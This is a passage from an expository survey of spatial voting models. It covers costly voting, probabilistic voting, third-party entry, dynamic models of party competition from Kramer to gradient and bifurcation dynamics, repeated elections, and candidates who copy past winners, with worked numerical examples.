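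The equilibrium fails when candidates care about their margin over the strongest rival. Moving from 1/6 to 1/3 cuts the centrist from a third of the vote to a quarter. The former partner at 1/6 also rises to a quarter, so the mover's deficit halves, from 16.7 percentage points to 8.3. Cox's theorem rules out every other set of positions, so these candidates have no pure equilibrium. Even a candidate who cares almost entirely about votes, and only very slightly about the leader's share, would move from 1/6 to 1/3.

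Osborne argues that vote maximisation is not a sensible objective in a race with more than two candidates. A winning candidate may gain votes by moving towards one neighbour, but give so many votes to the neighbour on the other side that she loses the election. If he is right, the five-candidate equilibrium should never have counted as a prediction about elections, although it may still describe where shops locate.

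With two candidates and full turnout, the objective matters much less. Duggan (2004), in *Candidate Objectives and Electoral Equilibrium*, shows that both candidates stand at the median in equilibrium, whether they want to win or want votes. He also reviews proofs that the result holds for candidates who care only about policy, provided their favourite policies lie on opposite sides of the median. If both stand at the median, a candidate who moves away loses, and the rival still enacts the median policy. If they stand anywhere else, at least one can move and get a better policy.

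### Voters who may stay at home

*Costly Voting in the Hotelling-Downs Model*, by Guy Wolf and Reshef Meir, drops the assumption that everyone votes. Each voter has a cost of voting between 0 and 1, drawn at random, independently of their position. The benefit of voting is the distance to the farther candidate minus the distance to the nearer one, and people vote if the benefit is at least as large as the cost.

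Suppose the candidates stand at 0.3 and 0.8. A voter at 0.2 is 0.1 from one and 0.6 from the other, so the benefit of voting is 0.5. For a voter at 0.5, the distances are 0.2 and 0.3, so the benefit is 0.1. If voting costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, half the voters at 0.2 turn out and a tenth of those at 0.5. If the candidates stand at the same point, the benefit is zero for everyone and nobody votes. Candidates who maximise votes therefore never share a position in equilibrium.

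When the left candidate moves outwards a little, the gap between the candidates widens. Voters behind the candidate then have more at stake, so more of them vote, while voters between the candidate and the midpoint have less at stake, so fewer of them vote. With uniform costs, both groups respond at the same rate, so the gain equals the loss when the groups are the same size. In a symmetric electorate, this puts the candidates at the first and third quartiles. Wolf and Meir prove that the quartiles are an equilibrium if the highest density of voters is at most four times the lowest. When voters are evenly spread, the only equilibrium is 0.25 and 0.75, with a turnout of 37.5 per cent.

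It would be natural to conclude that low turnout pushes candidates apart, but it does not. Let K(t) be the share of voters whose cost is at most t, let k(t) be the rate at which K rises, and let Δ be the gap between the candidates. With evenly spread voters, a candidate who moves outwards gains k(Δ) × (1 − Δ)/2 from the voters behind and loses K(Δ)/2 in the middle. In equilibrium, then,

k(Δ)/K(Δ) = 1/(1 − Δ).

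The left-hand side measures responsiveness, the proportional rise in turnout when slightly more is at stake. Suppose half the electorate never votes. K and k both halve, so their ratio stays the same and the candidates stay at the quartiles, even though turnout falls from 37.5 to 18.75 per cent. In another of Wolf and Meir's examples, half the electorate never votes and the voting costs of the rest tend to be low. Turnout is 26.9 per cent, still below the original level, but the gap between the candidates shrinks from 0.5 to 0.42.

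Small voting costs separate the candidates only slightly, and the candidates reach the quartiles only when costs are high enough to keep most people at home. If the cost distribution is K(t) = t^p, the equilibrium gap is p/(1 + p), so uniform costs (p = 1) give a gap of 0.5. At p = 2, voters are more responsive, the gap is 0.67 and turnout is 24.7 per cent. At p = 0.05, about four voters in five have a cost below 0.01, turnout is 86 per cent and the gap is just under 0.05.

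Wolf and Meir also vary the candidates' objective. Each candidate maximises their own vote minus β times the rival's, so a candidate with β = 0 cares only about their own votes and one with β = 1 cares only about the margin. β matters a great deal when voters can abstain, but it would make no difference if everyone voted, because every vote gained would be a vote the rival lost. For evenly spread voters and uniform costs, the gap is (1 − β)/2, and the candidates return to the median at β = 1.

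This smooth return to the median also depends on the assumption that voters do not mind being far from their own candidate as long as the other is farther away. Wolf and Meir relax it by multiplying the distance to the nearer candidate by 1 + α, where α measures alienation. At α = 1, if voters are evenly spread and candidates care only about their margin, any two positions between 1/3 and 2/3 form an equilibrium. If the candidates also care slightly about how many votes they get, the only equilibrium left is close to the most separated pair, 1/3 and 2/3.

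A pure equilibrium may not exist when most voters are near the two ends of the spectrum. Wolf and Meir study voters who follow the U-shaped arcsine distribution, with uniform costs and α = 1. They give a computer-assisted proof that no pure equilibrium exists for any β ≥ 0.9168, though they find one numerically at β = 0.90. Without alienation, the same electorate has an equilibrium for every β below 1.

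The proof for β = 1 relies on one candidate's margin being the other's deficit. A pure equilibrium then requires a position that no rival can beat, and no such position exists. But a candidate at 0.829 can lose by at most 0.82 per cent of the electorate, and by symmetry the same is true at 0.171. Candidates at these two points would tie, and neither could improve their margin by more than 0.82 per cent. If candidates ignore gains that small, they could stay there indefinitely.

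The equilibrium gap can also jump. Wolf and Meir construct a cost distribution, this time without alienation, that gives vote-seeking candidates three equilibria, with gaps of 0.33, 0.38 and 0.55. As β rises, the widest gap narrows gradually to 0.5. At β ≈ 0.064, that equilibrium merges with the middle one and both disappear, leaving only one with a gap of about 0.31. The distribution is contrived, but it shows that a tiny change in candidates' motives can change the predicted gap by about a fifth of the policy line.

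But costly voting does not always separate the candidates. In Wolf and Meir's model, voters act as if their own vote decided the election. Osborne describes an earlier model by John Ledyard, in which voters also consider how likely their vote is to matter. In his model, the candidates choose the same position and nobody votes. If voters' losses grow with the square of distance, that position is the mean of the voters' favourite points instead of the median. The effect of costly voting thus depends on how voters reason about whether to vote, which is hard to observe.

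### Voters who like one candidate better

Even if everyone votes, some may choose on grounds other than policy. The statistician Melvin Hinich used this possibility to argue, in *Equilibrium in spatial voting* (1977), that the median voter result is "an artifact". He assumed probabilistic voting, in which a voter's chance of supporting a candidate changes smoothly with the candidate's position. As Wolf and Meir summarise his result, the median is then an equilibrium only under a special symmetry.

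If voters also like one candidate more than the other for personal reasons, the equilibrium can move from the median to the mean. In the lopsided electorate, where a share x² of voters is to the left of x, the median is 0.707 and the mean is 0.667. Suppose voters lose the square of their distance from the winner, and each voter's personal liking for one candidate over the other is equally likely to be worth anything from −s to s. If s is 1 or more, personal liking can outweigh any difference in policy. A candidate's expected vote then depends only on the average squared distance to the voters, which is smallest at the mean, so both candidates converge there instead of at the median. In a symmetric electorate the mean and median coincide, so the equilibrium stays the same.

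When the likings are tiny, with s = 0.01, and both candidates start at the median, a candidate who moves left by 0.005 raises their expected vote to 51.9 per cent. Voters on the far left are farther from the median than those on the far right, so they care more about the move and are more likely to let it override their personal liking. With s = 0.0001, a move of only 0.00005 raises the expected vote to 52.0 per cent, so the gain in votes does not shrink with the likings, although the distance worth moving does.

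The median stops being an equilibrium as soon as voters have even the slightest personal preference between the candidates. *Political Equilibrium in Representative Democracy* (1989) reaches the same conclusion in general terms, finding that no policy near the median is a pure equilibrium either. Yet when these preferences are tiny, a candidate who moves far from the median still loses to one who stays there, so neither has a reason to go far.

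Osborne's separate reservation about Hinich's approach is that it takes the voting probabilities as given, and it is hard to know whether reasonable voters would behave that way. Duggan notes that probabilistic voting can also create existence problems in one dimension, where the standard model has none.

Matters are worse if all voters agree that one candidate is better. Karp, Schmidt and Streekstra (2024), in *Electoral competition with endogenous leadership*, study candidates who differ in valence, meaning appeal unrelated to policy, and in competence, the probability that they carry out what they announce. The candidates know only that the median voter's position is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. The stronger candidate wants to match the weaker one's policy, because the median voter then has no reason to choose the weaker candidate, who therefore wants a different policy.

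Suppose the candidates are equally competent, the voter's loss is the square of the distance, and the stronger candidate has an advantage in appeal worth 0.04. If the stronger candidate stands at 0, the weaker does best by standing 0.2 to one side, and wins 40 per cent of the time. The stronger can then move to the same point and win for certain, so the weaker has to move again. There is no pure equilibrium unless the advantage is so large that the stronger candidate cannot lose from the centre. Even a tiny advantage is enough to remove the pure equilibrium, but the moves are then small. The weaker candidate's best distance is the square root of the advantage, so an advantage of 0.0001 calls for a move of only 0.01.

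In the static game, candidates with unequal strengths usually have to randomise their positions. Karp and colleagues call such mixed equilibria "an artifact of static games". If a rival is about to pick a position at random, a candidate does better to wait and see it. They therefore let candidates choose when to announce. In the usual equilibrium the stronger candidate goes first, near the centre, and the weaker follows at some distance. This replaces random positions with definite ones, but only because each candidate can announce just once. If the stronger candidate could revise the platform, it would move towards the weaker candidate's position, and the weaker candidate would then want to move away.

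### A third party that enters later

If two candidates both stand at the median, 0.5, a third candidate at 0.49 gets 49.5 per cent of the vote and wins easily. The political scientist Thomas Palfrey analysed this threat in 1984, in a model that Osborne describes. Two established parties choose positions simultaneously, a third party then chooses its own, and all three maximise votes. With evenly spread voters, in one equilibrium the established parties stand at 1/4 and 3/4 and the newcomer stands at 1/2.

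The established parties get 37.5 per cent each and the newcomer gets 25. The left party would lose votes by moving in to 0.3 or out to 0.2. If it moves in to 0.3 to win more of the centre, the newcomer does better just outside it, with almost 30 per cent, and the left party gets about 22.5. If it moves out to 0.2, the gap between the established parties widens, and with the newcomer halfway between them, the left party gets about 34 per cent.

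The separation is large, but the certain entry of a third party is also a large change to the game. Suppose instead that the third party enters only one time in a hundred. The established parties still cannot both stay at 0.5. If one moves to 0.499, a newcomer would rather stand just to the right of 0.5 and squeeze the party that stayed. The party that moved would then get nearly half the vote instead of a quarter. It loses only 0.05 percentage points when nobody enters, so the move is worthwhile. Moving all the way to 0.25 would lose it 12.5 points when nobody enters, and the rare entry could make up no more than about a quarter of a point on average. A small risk of entry therefore upsets the equilibrium at the median without sending either party to the quartiles.

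Palfrey's newcomer also enters knowing that it will come last. The threat of entry moves parties to the quartiles only if newcomers will run for votes without expecting to win. A newcomer who ran only to win would be much easier to keep out. Against parties at 0.49 and 0.51, for example, it could get at most just under 49 per cent of the vote, by standing just outside one of them, and the other party would get 50 per cent.

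### Calvert's defence of convergence

Randall Calvert argued in 1985 that convergence is more robust than such examples suggest. He considered two candidates who may care about policy as well as office and may be unsure where the median voter stands. Drouvelis, Saporiti and Vriend (2011), in *Political Motivations and Electoral Competition*, summarise his result as showing that small departures from pure office-seeking and from certainty lead to only small departures from convergence.

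For example, suppose the left candidate's favourite policy is 0 and the right candidate's is 1. Each loses one unit for every unit of distance between the winning policy and their favourite, and holding office is worth w. The median voter is equally likely to be anywhere within h of 0.5. Moving inwards a little raises a candidate's chance of winning at a rate of 1/(4h), and a win is worth w plus the gap between the platforms. The cost is a slightly worse policy in the half of cases where the candidate wins anyway. Setting (w + Δ)/(4h) equal to 1/2 gives a gap of

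Δ = 2h − w,

or no gap at all if w is larger than 2h. If w = 0 and h = 0.05, the candidates stand at 0.45 and 0.55, although they would like 0 and 1. If office is worth 0.06, they stand at 0.48 and 0.52. If it is worth 0.1 or more, they meet at 0.5. Strong partisanship on its own produces little separation, because its effect is limited by how uncertain the candidates are about the voters.

This continuity in positions does not guarantee a pure equilibrium throughout. Drouvelis and colleagues let one candidate care more about office than the other. At low uncertainty, both stand at the expected median. As uncertainty grows, the pure equilibrium disappears, and both candidates randomise over positions on the same side of the median so that their rival cannot copy or undercut them. At still higher uncertainty, a pure equilibrium returns, first with the candidates at different positions on the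 same side and then with one on each side.

Duggan reports a similar pattern when there are several policy dimensions. Changing voters' preferences very slightly can destroy a pure equilibrium, but the mixed strategies that replace it put almost all their probability close to the old position, so a prediction of the old equilibrium would still be almost right. This result requires some flexibility in how indifferent voters choose, since mixed equilibria might not otherwise exist.

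Calvert's argument therefore answers many of the objections to two-candidate convergence. In the examples above, as voting costs, personal likings, a quality advantage, uncertainty about the median or the risk of a new party shrink towards zero, so does the distance that candidates want to move, even where the slightest change eliminates the pure equilibrium. The large separations come from large changes, such as costs that keep 62.5 per cent of voters at home or a third party that is certain to run. Wolf and Meir's contrived cost distribution is an exception, because a slight change in the candidates' motives makes the gap collapse.

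Another exception arises when elections repeat. Osborne describes a model by the economist Joseph Harrington in which politicians care mostly about winning and only a little about policy. Once they retire, they can no longer win, so they care only about policy. This gives them a reason, while in office, to help their party's next candidate, which can lead them to carry out policies that differ from the rival party's. In the single election that Calvert studied, the same slight interest in policy would have almost no effect.

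His result does not cover races with three or more candidates, where Tomlinson and colleagues find static predictions sensitive to small changes in assumptions. Some of these assumptions cannot change gradually. The number of candidates changes by at least one, and there are only two rules for ties. Others can, for example the weight that five candidates put on the leader's vote, but any weight above zero removes their equilibrium. Static theory is therefore much more reliable for two candidates than for five.

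Tomlinson and colleagues point out that the rule for ties has no effect on their copying process, which converges to the centre with up to four candidates. But this is because their candidates start spread smoothly along the line, so exact ties never occur. The rule would matter if many candidates started at exactly 0.5. A candidate at 0.49 running against two of them would lose under left–right tie-breaking but win under an equal split, so the next round of candidates would copy a different winner.

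## Two parties over a sequence of elections

Static theory predicts that two parties competing on a line will choose the median, but it usually predicts nothing in two or more dimensions. A dynamic model should therefore show whether parties that start elsewhere on the line end up at the median, and whether winning platforms follow any pattern when every platform can lose.

### A challenger who maximises votes

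The political scientist Gerald Kramer proposed an early model of this kind in 1977. As Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2005) describe it in *Satisficing and Selection in Electoral Competition*, each election has the same three steps.

1. The party that won last time keeps its platform.
2. The other party picks the platform that wins the most votes against it.
3. The winner carries out its platform and has to defend it at the next election.

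Each challenger in Kramer's model chooses the platform that wins the most votes in the current election, without considering later ones. Suppose 101 voters stand at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and the incumbent is at 0.3. A challenger just to the right of 0.3 gets all 70 voters on that side, and no platform gets more. At 0.32 or beyond, the challenger no longer has the voter at 0.31. The winning platform therefore moves by less than 0.02 per election and needs more than ten elections to get from 0.3 to 0.5. A challenger who went straight to 0.5 would be unbeatable in later elections, but would win only 60 votes in this one, so it stays close to the incumbent. On a line, Kramer's parties approach the static prediction, the median voter's position, but slowly.

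When every platform can be beaten, each can still be judged by the largest number of votes that any rival could win against it. The smallest of these numbers is the minmax number, and the platforms that achieve it form the minmax set. On a line with an odd number of voters, this set is just the median. Kramer proved that winning platforms converge to the minmax set in any number of dimensions.

The three voters used earlier are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If a platform lies outside their triangle, some rival is closer to all three and can win 3–0. If it lies inside the triangle or on an edge, some rival is closer to two voters, but none is closer to all three. The minmax number is therefore 2, and the minmax set is the whole triangle.

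Now let the incumbent be at (0.69, 0.69), just outside. A platform at (0.69, −0.68) would win 2–1, and was the next step in the earlier chain to (1.67, 1.67). Kramer's challenger maximises votes, so it never takes that step when a platform such as (0.5, 0.5) wins 3–0. This keeps the parties from following the chain outward.

In *Dynamical Convergence in the Euclidean Spatial Model*, Tovey (1992) shows why this works in general. Suppose a platform y beats x with more votes than the minmax number. Everyone who votes for y is on y's side of the line halfway between x and y. If a minmax platform z were on x's side, shifting z slightly in the direction from x to y would bring it closer to all of those voters. The shifted platform would then beat z with more votes than the minmax number, which contradicts the definition of a minmax platform. So every platform in the minmax set is closer to y than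 to x, and each such victory moves policy closer to all of them.

Tovey is not fully satisfied with the result. The theorem fixes the direction of movement but not its size. Against (0.69, 0.69), a challenger at (0.68, 0.68) also wins 3–0, and ever smaller steps may never reach the triangle. The process can also leave the minmax set after reaching it. An incumbent at (0.3, 0.3) loses 2–1 both to (0.4, 0.4), inside the triangle, and to (0.69, 0.69), outside it, and Kramer's rule allows either. If the minmax set is a single point that some rival can beat, the next winner must be outside it.

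The whole triangle is also a vague forecast. The forecast is narrower with five voters at the corners of a regular pentagon, where the minmax set is the small pentagon enclosed by the diagonals, about 15 per cent of the large pentagon's area.

Tovey gets a stronger kind of convergence by giving the incumbent an advantage. Voters switch to the challenger only if it is closer to them by more than some distance ε. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the electorate in half, and its radius r measures how lopsided the electorate is. If ε is greater than 2r, any sequence of winning platforms reaches an unbeatable one within

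(D − r)/(ε − 2r)

elections, rounded up, where D is the starting distance from the centre of the yolk. It doesn't matter how challengers choose their platforms. For the three voters above, r is 0.293, so ε has to exceed 0.586. With ε = 0.8, even a start at (1.67, 1.67) leads to an unbeatable platform in at most eight elections. But two of the triangle's sides have length 1, so an advantage of 0.8 is enormous. The guarantee is more useful for electorates that are closer to symmetrical.

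### A challenger who searches

Kramer's challenger knows exactly which platform would win the most votes. Bendor and colleagues consider this a lot to expect of any politician or adviser. They assume instead that winners keep their platforms and losers search for another. The challenger may search well or badly, as long as its chance of trying a platform it has not used before stays above some fixed positive minimum until it has tried them all.

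The list of possible platforms is finite, the number of voters is odd, and no voter is indifferent between two different platforms. The top cycle is the set of platforms that a chain of majority votes can reach from every other platform. If one platform beats all others, it is its only member. Every platform in the top cycle beats every platform outside it.

The incumbent keeps its platform until another beats it, and no platform outside the top cycle can beat one inside. So once a platform in the top cycle wins, no platform outside can replace it. While the incumbent is outside, a searching challenger will eventually find a better platform. The main result is therefore that, with probability one, winning platforms enter the top cycle and never leave.

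On a line, the top cycle is the platform closest to the median, so this model and the static one predict the same winning platform. If challengers pick platforms at random, the winning platform gets close to the median quickly but takes much longer to reach it. Suppose there are 101 evenly spaced platforms from 0 to 1 and the median voter is at 0.5. When the incumbent is at 0.3, 39 platforms are closer to the median, so the challenger has about a 39 per cent chance of beating the incumbent outright. When the incumbent is at 0.49, only one platform is closer, and finding it takes about 100 elections on average.

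The models differ in how a losing party behaves. Bendor and colleagues assume that a party that has just lost always has some chance of changing its platform. Even if both parties stand at the median, one of them loses, and sooner or later a loser will move away, so identical platforms cannot last. In the simulations of Kollman, Miller and Page, by contrast, a losing party that cannot find more votes stays where it is, so on a line both parties settle at the median.

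Bendor and colleagues show that their result still holds when politicians also care about policy and vote share. Each politician then has an aspiration level that drifts towards recent results, and searches for a new platform whenever a result falls below that level. Two identical platforms give the same policy whoever wins, so politicians who care only about policy get used to it and stop searching. Those who care at all about winning or vote share keep searching, because these still vary by chance and sometimes fall below their aspirations.

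The authors consider the lack of convergence a strength of the model, because real parties rarely have identical platforms. But with the incumbent at the median and voters' views fixed, a challenger can win only by adopting the same platform and then winning more of the indifferent voters by chance. If both parties are equally likely to win such a tie, the challenger's chance of winning is half its chance of matching the incumbent. A blind searcher is on average 0.25 from the median and wins about one election in 200. A challenger that matched the incumbent half the time would win one election in four, but then the platforms would be identical in half of all elections. The model therefore can't produce frequent changes of office without also making the parties' platforms identical much of the time. Shifting voter opinion would loosen this constraint, but the authors leave that for later work.

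In the plane, the top cycle usually contains every platform, so the theorem rules none out. Some platforms still win much more often than others. If challengers choose at random among the five platforms from the earlier chain, with the same three voters, the long-run share of elections that each platform wins follows from which platforms beat it.

| Platform | Loses to | Share of elections won |
|---|---|---|
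| (0.3, 0.3) | (0.69, 0.69) | 30% |
| (0.69, 0.69) | (0.69, −0.68) | 40% |
| (0.69, −0.68) | (0.3, 0.3), (−0.68, −0.68) | 21% |
| (−0.68, −0.68) | (0.3, 0.3), (0.69, 0.69), (1.67, 1.67) | 7% |
| (1.67, 1.67) | (0.3, 0.3), (0.69, 0.69), (0.69, −0.68) | 2% |

Blind challengers rarely follow the path to (1.67, 1.67) all the way, and when they do, the platform soon loses. Bendor and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If search is blind and the top cycle contains every platform, a platform that covers another wins more often than it in the long run. They also simulated elections in two dimensions, with 1,000 runs of 1,000 elections for each setting. Winning platforms clustered near the centre when the uncovered set was small and spread out as it grew. The pattern persisted but was weaker when challengers searched near their own favourite policy. For an electorate without a median,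 these results are more informative than either the top cycle or the statement that no equilibrium exists.

Bendor and colleagues also use their theorem against Kramer's result. If his challenger occasionally makes a mistake, and that mistake could be any platform, winning platforms end up in the top cycle instead of the minmax set, however rare the mistakes are. Voters reject most mistakes, but they accept any that beats the incumbent. The theorem describes the very long run, so a challenger who seldom errs could still spend most elections near the minmax set. Bendor and colleagues also concede that the top cycle's victory is "hollow" where the top cycle is the whole plane.

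### Parties that follow the gradient

Miller and Stadler (1998) use probabilistic voting, unlike the models so far, in which a platform either beats another or doesn't. Both parties continuously adjust their platforms in the direction that raises their own vote (gradient dynamics). Wherever they start, the parties converge to the average of the voters' favourite positions, with more weight on voters who hold stronger views.

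This result is much stronger than Kramer's because the parties converge to a single stable fixed point from every starting position. With equal weights, the three voters in the triangle would draw both parties to (1/3, 1/3). On a line, the parties go to the mean, as in the static models of probabilistic voting, rather than to the median, which is the best-known static prediction. However, *The Dynamics of Adaptive Parties under Spatial Voting*, Miller and Stadler's 1994 version, finds that if voters weigh issues in a nonlinear way, there can be several equilibria and perhaps endless cycles.

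Abstention can also upset the result. Stadler (2000), in *Abstention in Dynamical Models of Spatial Voting*, lets people stay at home when a party is far from their views. A voter at distance d from a party turns out for it with probability e^(−kd²), in addition to having to prefer it. Let s measure how sharply voters respond to a small difference between the parties, and let the electorate be normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If this is the only reason people abstain, parties that both stand at the mean will stay there as long as

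2s(4kσ² − 1) < k.

With σ = 1, this always holds if k is at most 1/4, meaning at least 78 per cent of voters one standard deviation away would still turn out. At k = 1, only 37 per cent of them would, and the parties stay together only if s is below 1/6. Above that, any small difference between them grows. More attentive voters drive the parties apart because, once one party moves slightly left, the other gains more from voters on the right than it loses in the middle by moving right.

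### Resting points that appear out of the blue

Stadler's condition says when parties at the mean begin to separate, but not where they go. Börgers, Boghosian and colleagues (2023), in *A blue sky bifurcation in the dynamics of political candidates*, follow them further. Two candidates, L and R, stand at ℓ and r on a line and move according to

dℓ/dt = α ∂S_L/∂ℓ and dr/dt = β ∂S_R/∂r.

Here S_L is the share of the electorate that votes for L, and α and β measure how willing each candidate is to move for votes. People vote for the nearer candidate or not at all, and someone at distance d from that candidate votes with probability e^(−d/γ). In the model, γ is called loyalty, since a high γ means that people are likely to vote even for a candidate who is far from their views.

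Suppose the electorate has two equal camps centred on −1 and 1. R stays at 1 and L starts at −1. As L moves right, it takes voters in the centre from R but loses some on the far left to abstention. If loyalty is high, the gain always exceeds the loss, and L keeps moving until it meets R. As loyalty falls, L slows down, most of all at a point on the left. When γ is slightly above 4, L's speed at that point reaches zero.

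Below this value there are two fixed points. The left one is stable, because L moves right when it is to the left of this point and moves left when it is between the two points. The right one is unstable, and past it L would again move towards R. Since L starts at −1, it stops at the stable point. A tiny fall in loyalty therefore makes L's final position jump from 1 to somewhere left of the centre. Mathematicians call this a blue sky bifurcation, because the two fixed points appear together where there were none before.

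The same jump occurs when R also moves, if R does so only a tenth as readily as L. At γ = 3.8, L goes all the way across to meet R, but at γ = 3.78 it stays on the left. The two electorates are almost identical, since a voter one unit from a candidate turns out with probability 76.9 per cent in the first case and 76.8 per cent in the second. In the calculations, there is no jump if the electorate has a single peak, or if both candidates are about equally willing to move.

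Börgers and colleagues describe this as a jump in the optimal position, but strictly it is a jump in the position a candidate reaches by small steps. With R fixed at 1 and γ = 3, their formula gives L about 44.5 per cent of the electorate at the stable point, near −0.77, but about 48 per cent right next to R. A candidate who could compare all positions would therefore still move next to R. The best position also jumps, but not until γ has fallen to about 2.3. L's vote has two peaks, one near the left camp and one beside R. Their heights change gradually as loyalty falls, and when the left peak becomes the higher one, the best position moves from beside R to the left peak.

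The positions where the candidates can settle apart are local equilibria, which do not depend on α and β and which a static analysis could also find. The dynamic model adds a way to determine which of these equilibria the candidates reach, or whether they meet instead, from their starting positions and relative speeds. This is useful if someone can measure how readily each candidate moves. Otherwise, the model replaces uncertainty about the equilibrium with uncertainty about α and β.

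Borgers, Dragovic and Kirshtein (2025), in *Candidate Voter Dynamics*, let the voters move too. Voters move towards others whose opinions are close to their own, and an open-mindedness parameter sets how close those opinions must be. An electorate that starts with a single peak can then split into several clusters, so this model can produce the polarisation that the earlier model had to assume. The candidates' final positions jump as loyalty, open-mindedness or willingness to move varies. In one example, making voters more open-minded leaves the candidates further apart, because the voters form a slightly larger group in the centre and L turns back to win its votes. With three candidates, two sometimes occupy the same position for a while and then separate.

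The authors say they have no overall picture of how the results depend on the parameters, and they offer only examples. In both papers they speculate, without testing the idea, that a jump of this kind might help explain why many Americans were open to the claim that the 2020 election was fraudulent, since the winning strategy had suddenly changed.

Jones, Sirianni and Fu (2021), in *Polarization, Abstention, and the Median Voter Theorem*, add third parties. The two main parties adjust at the same rate. Each voter supports one of them, supports an extreme third party or abstains, with probabilities that depend on distance. The electorate again consists of two camps. Depending on how far apart the camps are, the main parties meet in the middle, separate but stay between the camps, or end up further apart than the camps.

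A simplified version, with third parties at 0 and 1 and everyone voting for the nearest party, shows why. If both main parties are at 0.5, the left one gets the voters between 0.25 and 0.5. When it moves slightly left, it gains a band of voters around 0.25 and loses an equally wide band around 0.5, so it moves as soon as voters are denser at 0.25 than at 0.5. If each camp has a standard deviation of 0.1, this happens when the camps' centres are about 0.31 apart. When the centres are about 0.39 apart, the parties are as far apart as the camps, and when the centres are farther apart than that, the parties are more extreme than the camps.

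Jones and colleagues also ran the full model on two real distributions of American opinion. With survey data from 2017, where the median was about 0.42, the parties settled at about 0.25 and 0.51. With estimates for Twitter users, where the median was about 0.57, they settled at about 0.2 and 0.65. The gap between the parties is considerable even with the survey data, which do not have two clear peaks. However, Jones and colleagues chose values that looked plausible for the turnout and third-party voting parameters instead of estimating them, so the results illustrate how the model behaves with a realistic electorate but do not test it.

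### Parties and voters who plan ahead

All of these parties are short-sighted. In *Repeated Downsian Electoral Competition*, Duggan and Fey (2006) show that parties and voters who understand the whole sequence of elections may not behave more predictably. In their model, two parties that care only about winning choose platforms simultaneously in each of an infinite sequence of elections. Voters care about both current and future policies, with a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 1/2, the current term matters as much to a voter as all later terms together.

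If δ is above 1/2 for every voter, any sequence of policies can occur in equilibrium. The parties could stay at 0.9 forever, or alternate between 0 and 1.

To see how, suppose both parties are supposed to offer x in every election, and party A instead offers y, which most voters prefer. Everyone expects the following. If A wins, both parties will go back to x for good. If B wins, both will switch to y for good. A voter who prefers y can therefore have y now and x afterwards by voting for A, or x now and y afterwards by voting for B. Voting for B is better by

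(2δ − 1)(u(y) − u(x)),

where u is the value that the voter puts on a policy in each term. This is positive when δ is above 1/2. So the voters who like A's new platform vote against A, and A has no reason to offer it.

Duggan and Fey exclude the more obviously artificial equilibria, although it is still hard to imagine a real electorate behaving like this. Parties and voters can react only to past platforms and winners, not to how anyone voted. All voters act as if their own vote were decisive, and indifferent voters toss a fair coin. The result also doesn't require unusual patience. Someone who discounts the future by 5 per cent a year has a discount factor of about 0.81 over a four-year term.

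A median makes outcomes even harder to predict. If one exists, the number of voters is odd, and the parties' discount factors are at least 1/2, any sequence of policies can occur in equilibrium as long as voters care about the future at all. The median helps sustain these equilibria because it is part of the punishment for a party that departs from the expected platform.

Although the repeated game yields few predictions when players are patient, it yields the static results when they are impatient enough. Duggan and Fey prove that both parties must choose a policy at the median in every election if voters' common discount factor is below 1/2, the parties' discount factors are below 1/3, the number of voters is odd, and voters' losses grow with the square of distance. In several dimensions, there is usually no median, and then no equilibrium exists if voters are sufficiently impatient, as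 in the static game.

The adaptive models avoid this problem by specifying a rule for each party. Their forecasts depend on that rule, however, and even on a line, reasonable rules give different predictions about whether the loser stays close to the winner. In a forward-looking model, the modeler must instead choose which strategies to allow. If parties and voters must ignore the past, Duggan and Fey's model again allows only unbeatable policies. Forand (2010), in *Two-Party Competition with Persistent Policies*, uses Kramer's timing, in which the incumbent's policy stays fixed and only the opposition chooses a new one, and looks for equilibria in which play depends only on the current situation. His parties care about policy and look ahead. They take turns in office, and their policies settle at equal distances on either side of the median, never very far from it. This definite forecast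 of divergence and alternation comes from the timing, the parties' motives and the limits on what they can react to, since repetition alone leaves every sequence of policies possible.

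## Candidates who copy past winners

Copying the last winner is easier than searching for a better platform, because a candidate only has to know who won and doesn't have to try out new platforms. Most earlier dynamic models had only two parties, but Tomlinson and colleagues work out where copying leads for any number of candidates. They prove that, when voters are evenly spread, copying takes candidates to the centre if two, three or four run in each election, but not if five or more do. In Cox's static theory, candidates choose the centre if two run, but not if three or more do.

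### The copying rule

Each generation consists of an unlimited number of simultaneous elections, all with k candidates and the same evenly spread voters. The winner distribution F_t(x) is the share of generation t's winners who stand at x or to its left. Each candidate in the next generation copies the position of one of these winners, chosen at random. The first candidates come from a distribution F₀ that is symmetric around 0.5 and has no point masses, meaning that no single point holds a positive share of the candidates. Positional ties therefore never occur.

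The same rule can describe how crowded each position becomes. Let f_t(x) be the density of winners at x, on a scale where an even spread has density 1, and let W(x) be the chance that a candidate at x beats k − 1 opponents drawn from the current population. Then

f_t(x) = k × W(x) × f_{t−1}(x).

In elections with k candidates, a position becomes more common if the candidates who hold it win more than 1/k of the time. This is the replicator dynamics of evolutionary biology, with the chance of winning an election in place of fitness.

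Suppose three candidates run and the starting positions are evenly spread. A candidate at 0.5 wins whenever both rivals are on the same side, which happens half the time. When the rivals are on opposite sides, the candidate wins only if they are far enough away, which happens one time in six. The candidate's overall chance of winning, W(0.5), is therefore 7/12, so the density at the centre rises from 1 to 1.75 in one generation. A candidate at 0 never wins, because the nearest rival always gets more votes, so the density there drops to zero.

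### Two, three and four candidates

With two candidates, the one nearer the centre wins, which led to the earlier rule F′ = 2F². Applying it t times to the starting share gives

F_t(x) = [2F₀(x)]^(2^t) / 2.

For an even start and x = 0.4, this gives the sequence calculated earlier, which falls from 0.4 to 0.014 in four generations. The exponent is 2^t because each winner has beaten one rival, and both copied candidates who had each beaten one rival, so a winner in generation t is the most central of 2^t starting positions. By the eighth generation, each winner is the most central of 256 starting positions, and more than 99 per cent of winners stand between 0.49 and 0.51.

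With three candidates, the most central one can lose when it has a rival on each side, so there is no such simple formula. Tomlinson and colleagues add up arrangements in which someone between x and 1 − x is certain to win. Candidates in this interval are called inner and the rest outer, and p is the share of candidates to the left of x.

- All three are in the same half of the line and at least one is inner. This has probability 1/4 − 2p³.
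- All three are inner, but not all in the same half: 6(1/2 − p)³.
- Two are outer in one half, and one is inner in the other half: 6p²(1/2 − p).
- One half has an outer and an inner candidate, and the other half has an inner one: 12p(1/2 − p)².

The total is 1 − 3p/2 − 2p³. An outer candidate wins at most the rest of the time, and half of those winners are on the left, so

F_t(x) ≤ (3/4)F_{t−1}(x) + F_{t−1}(x)³.

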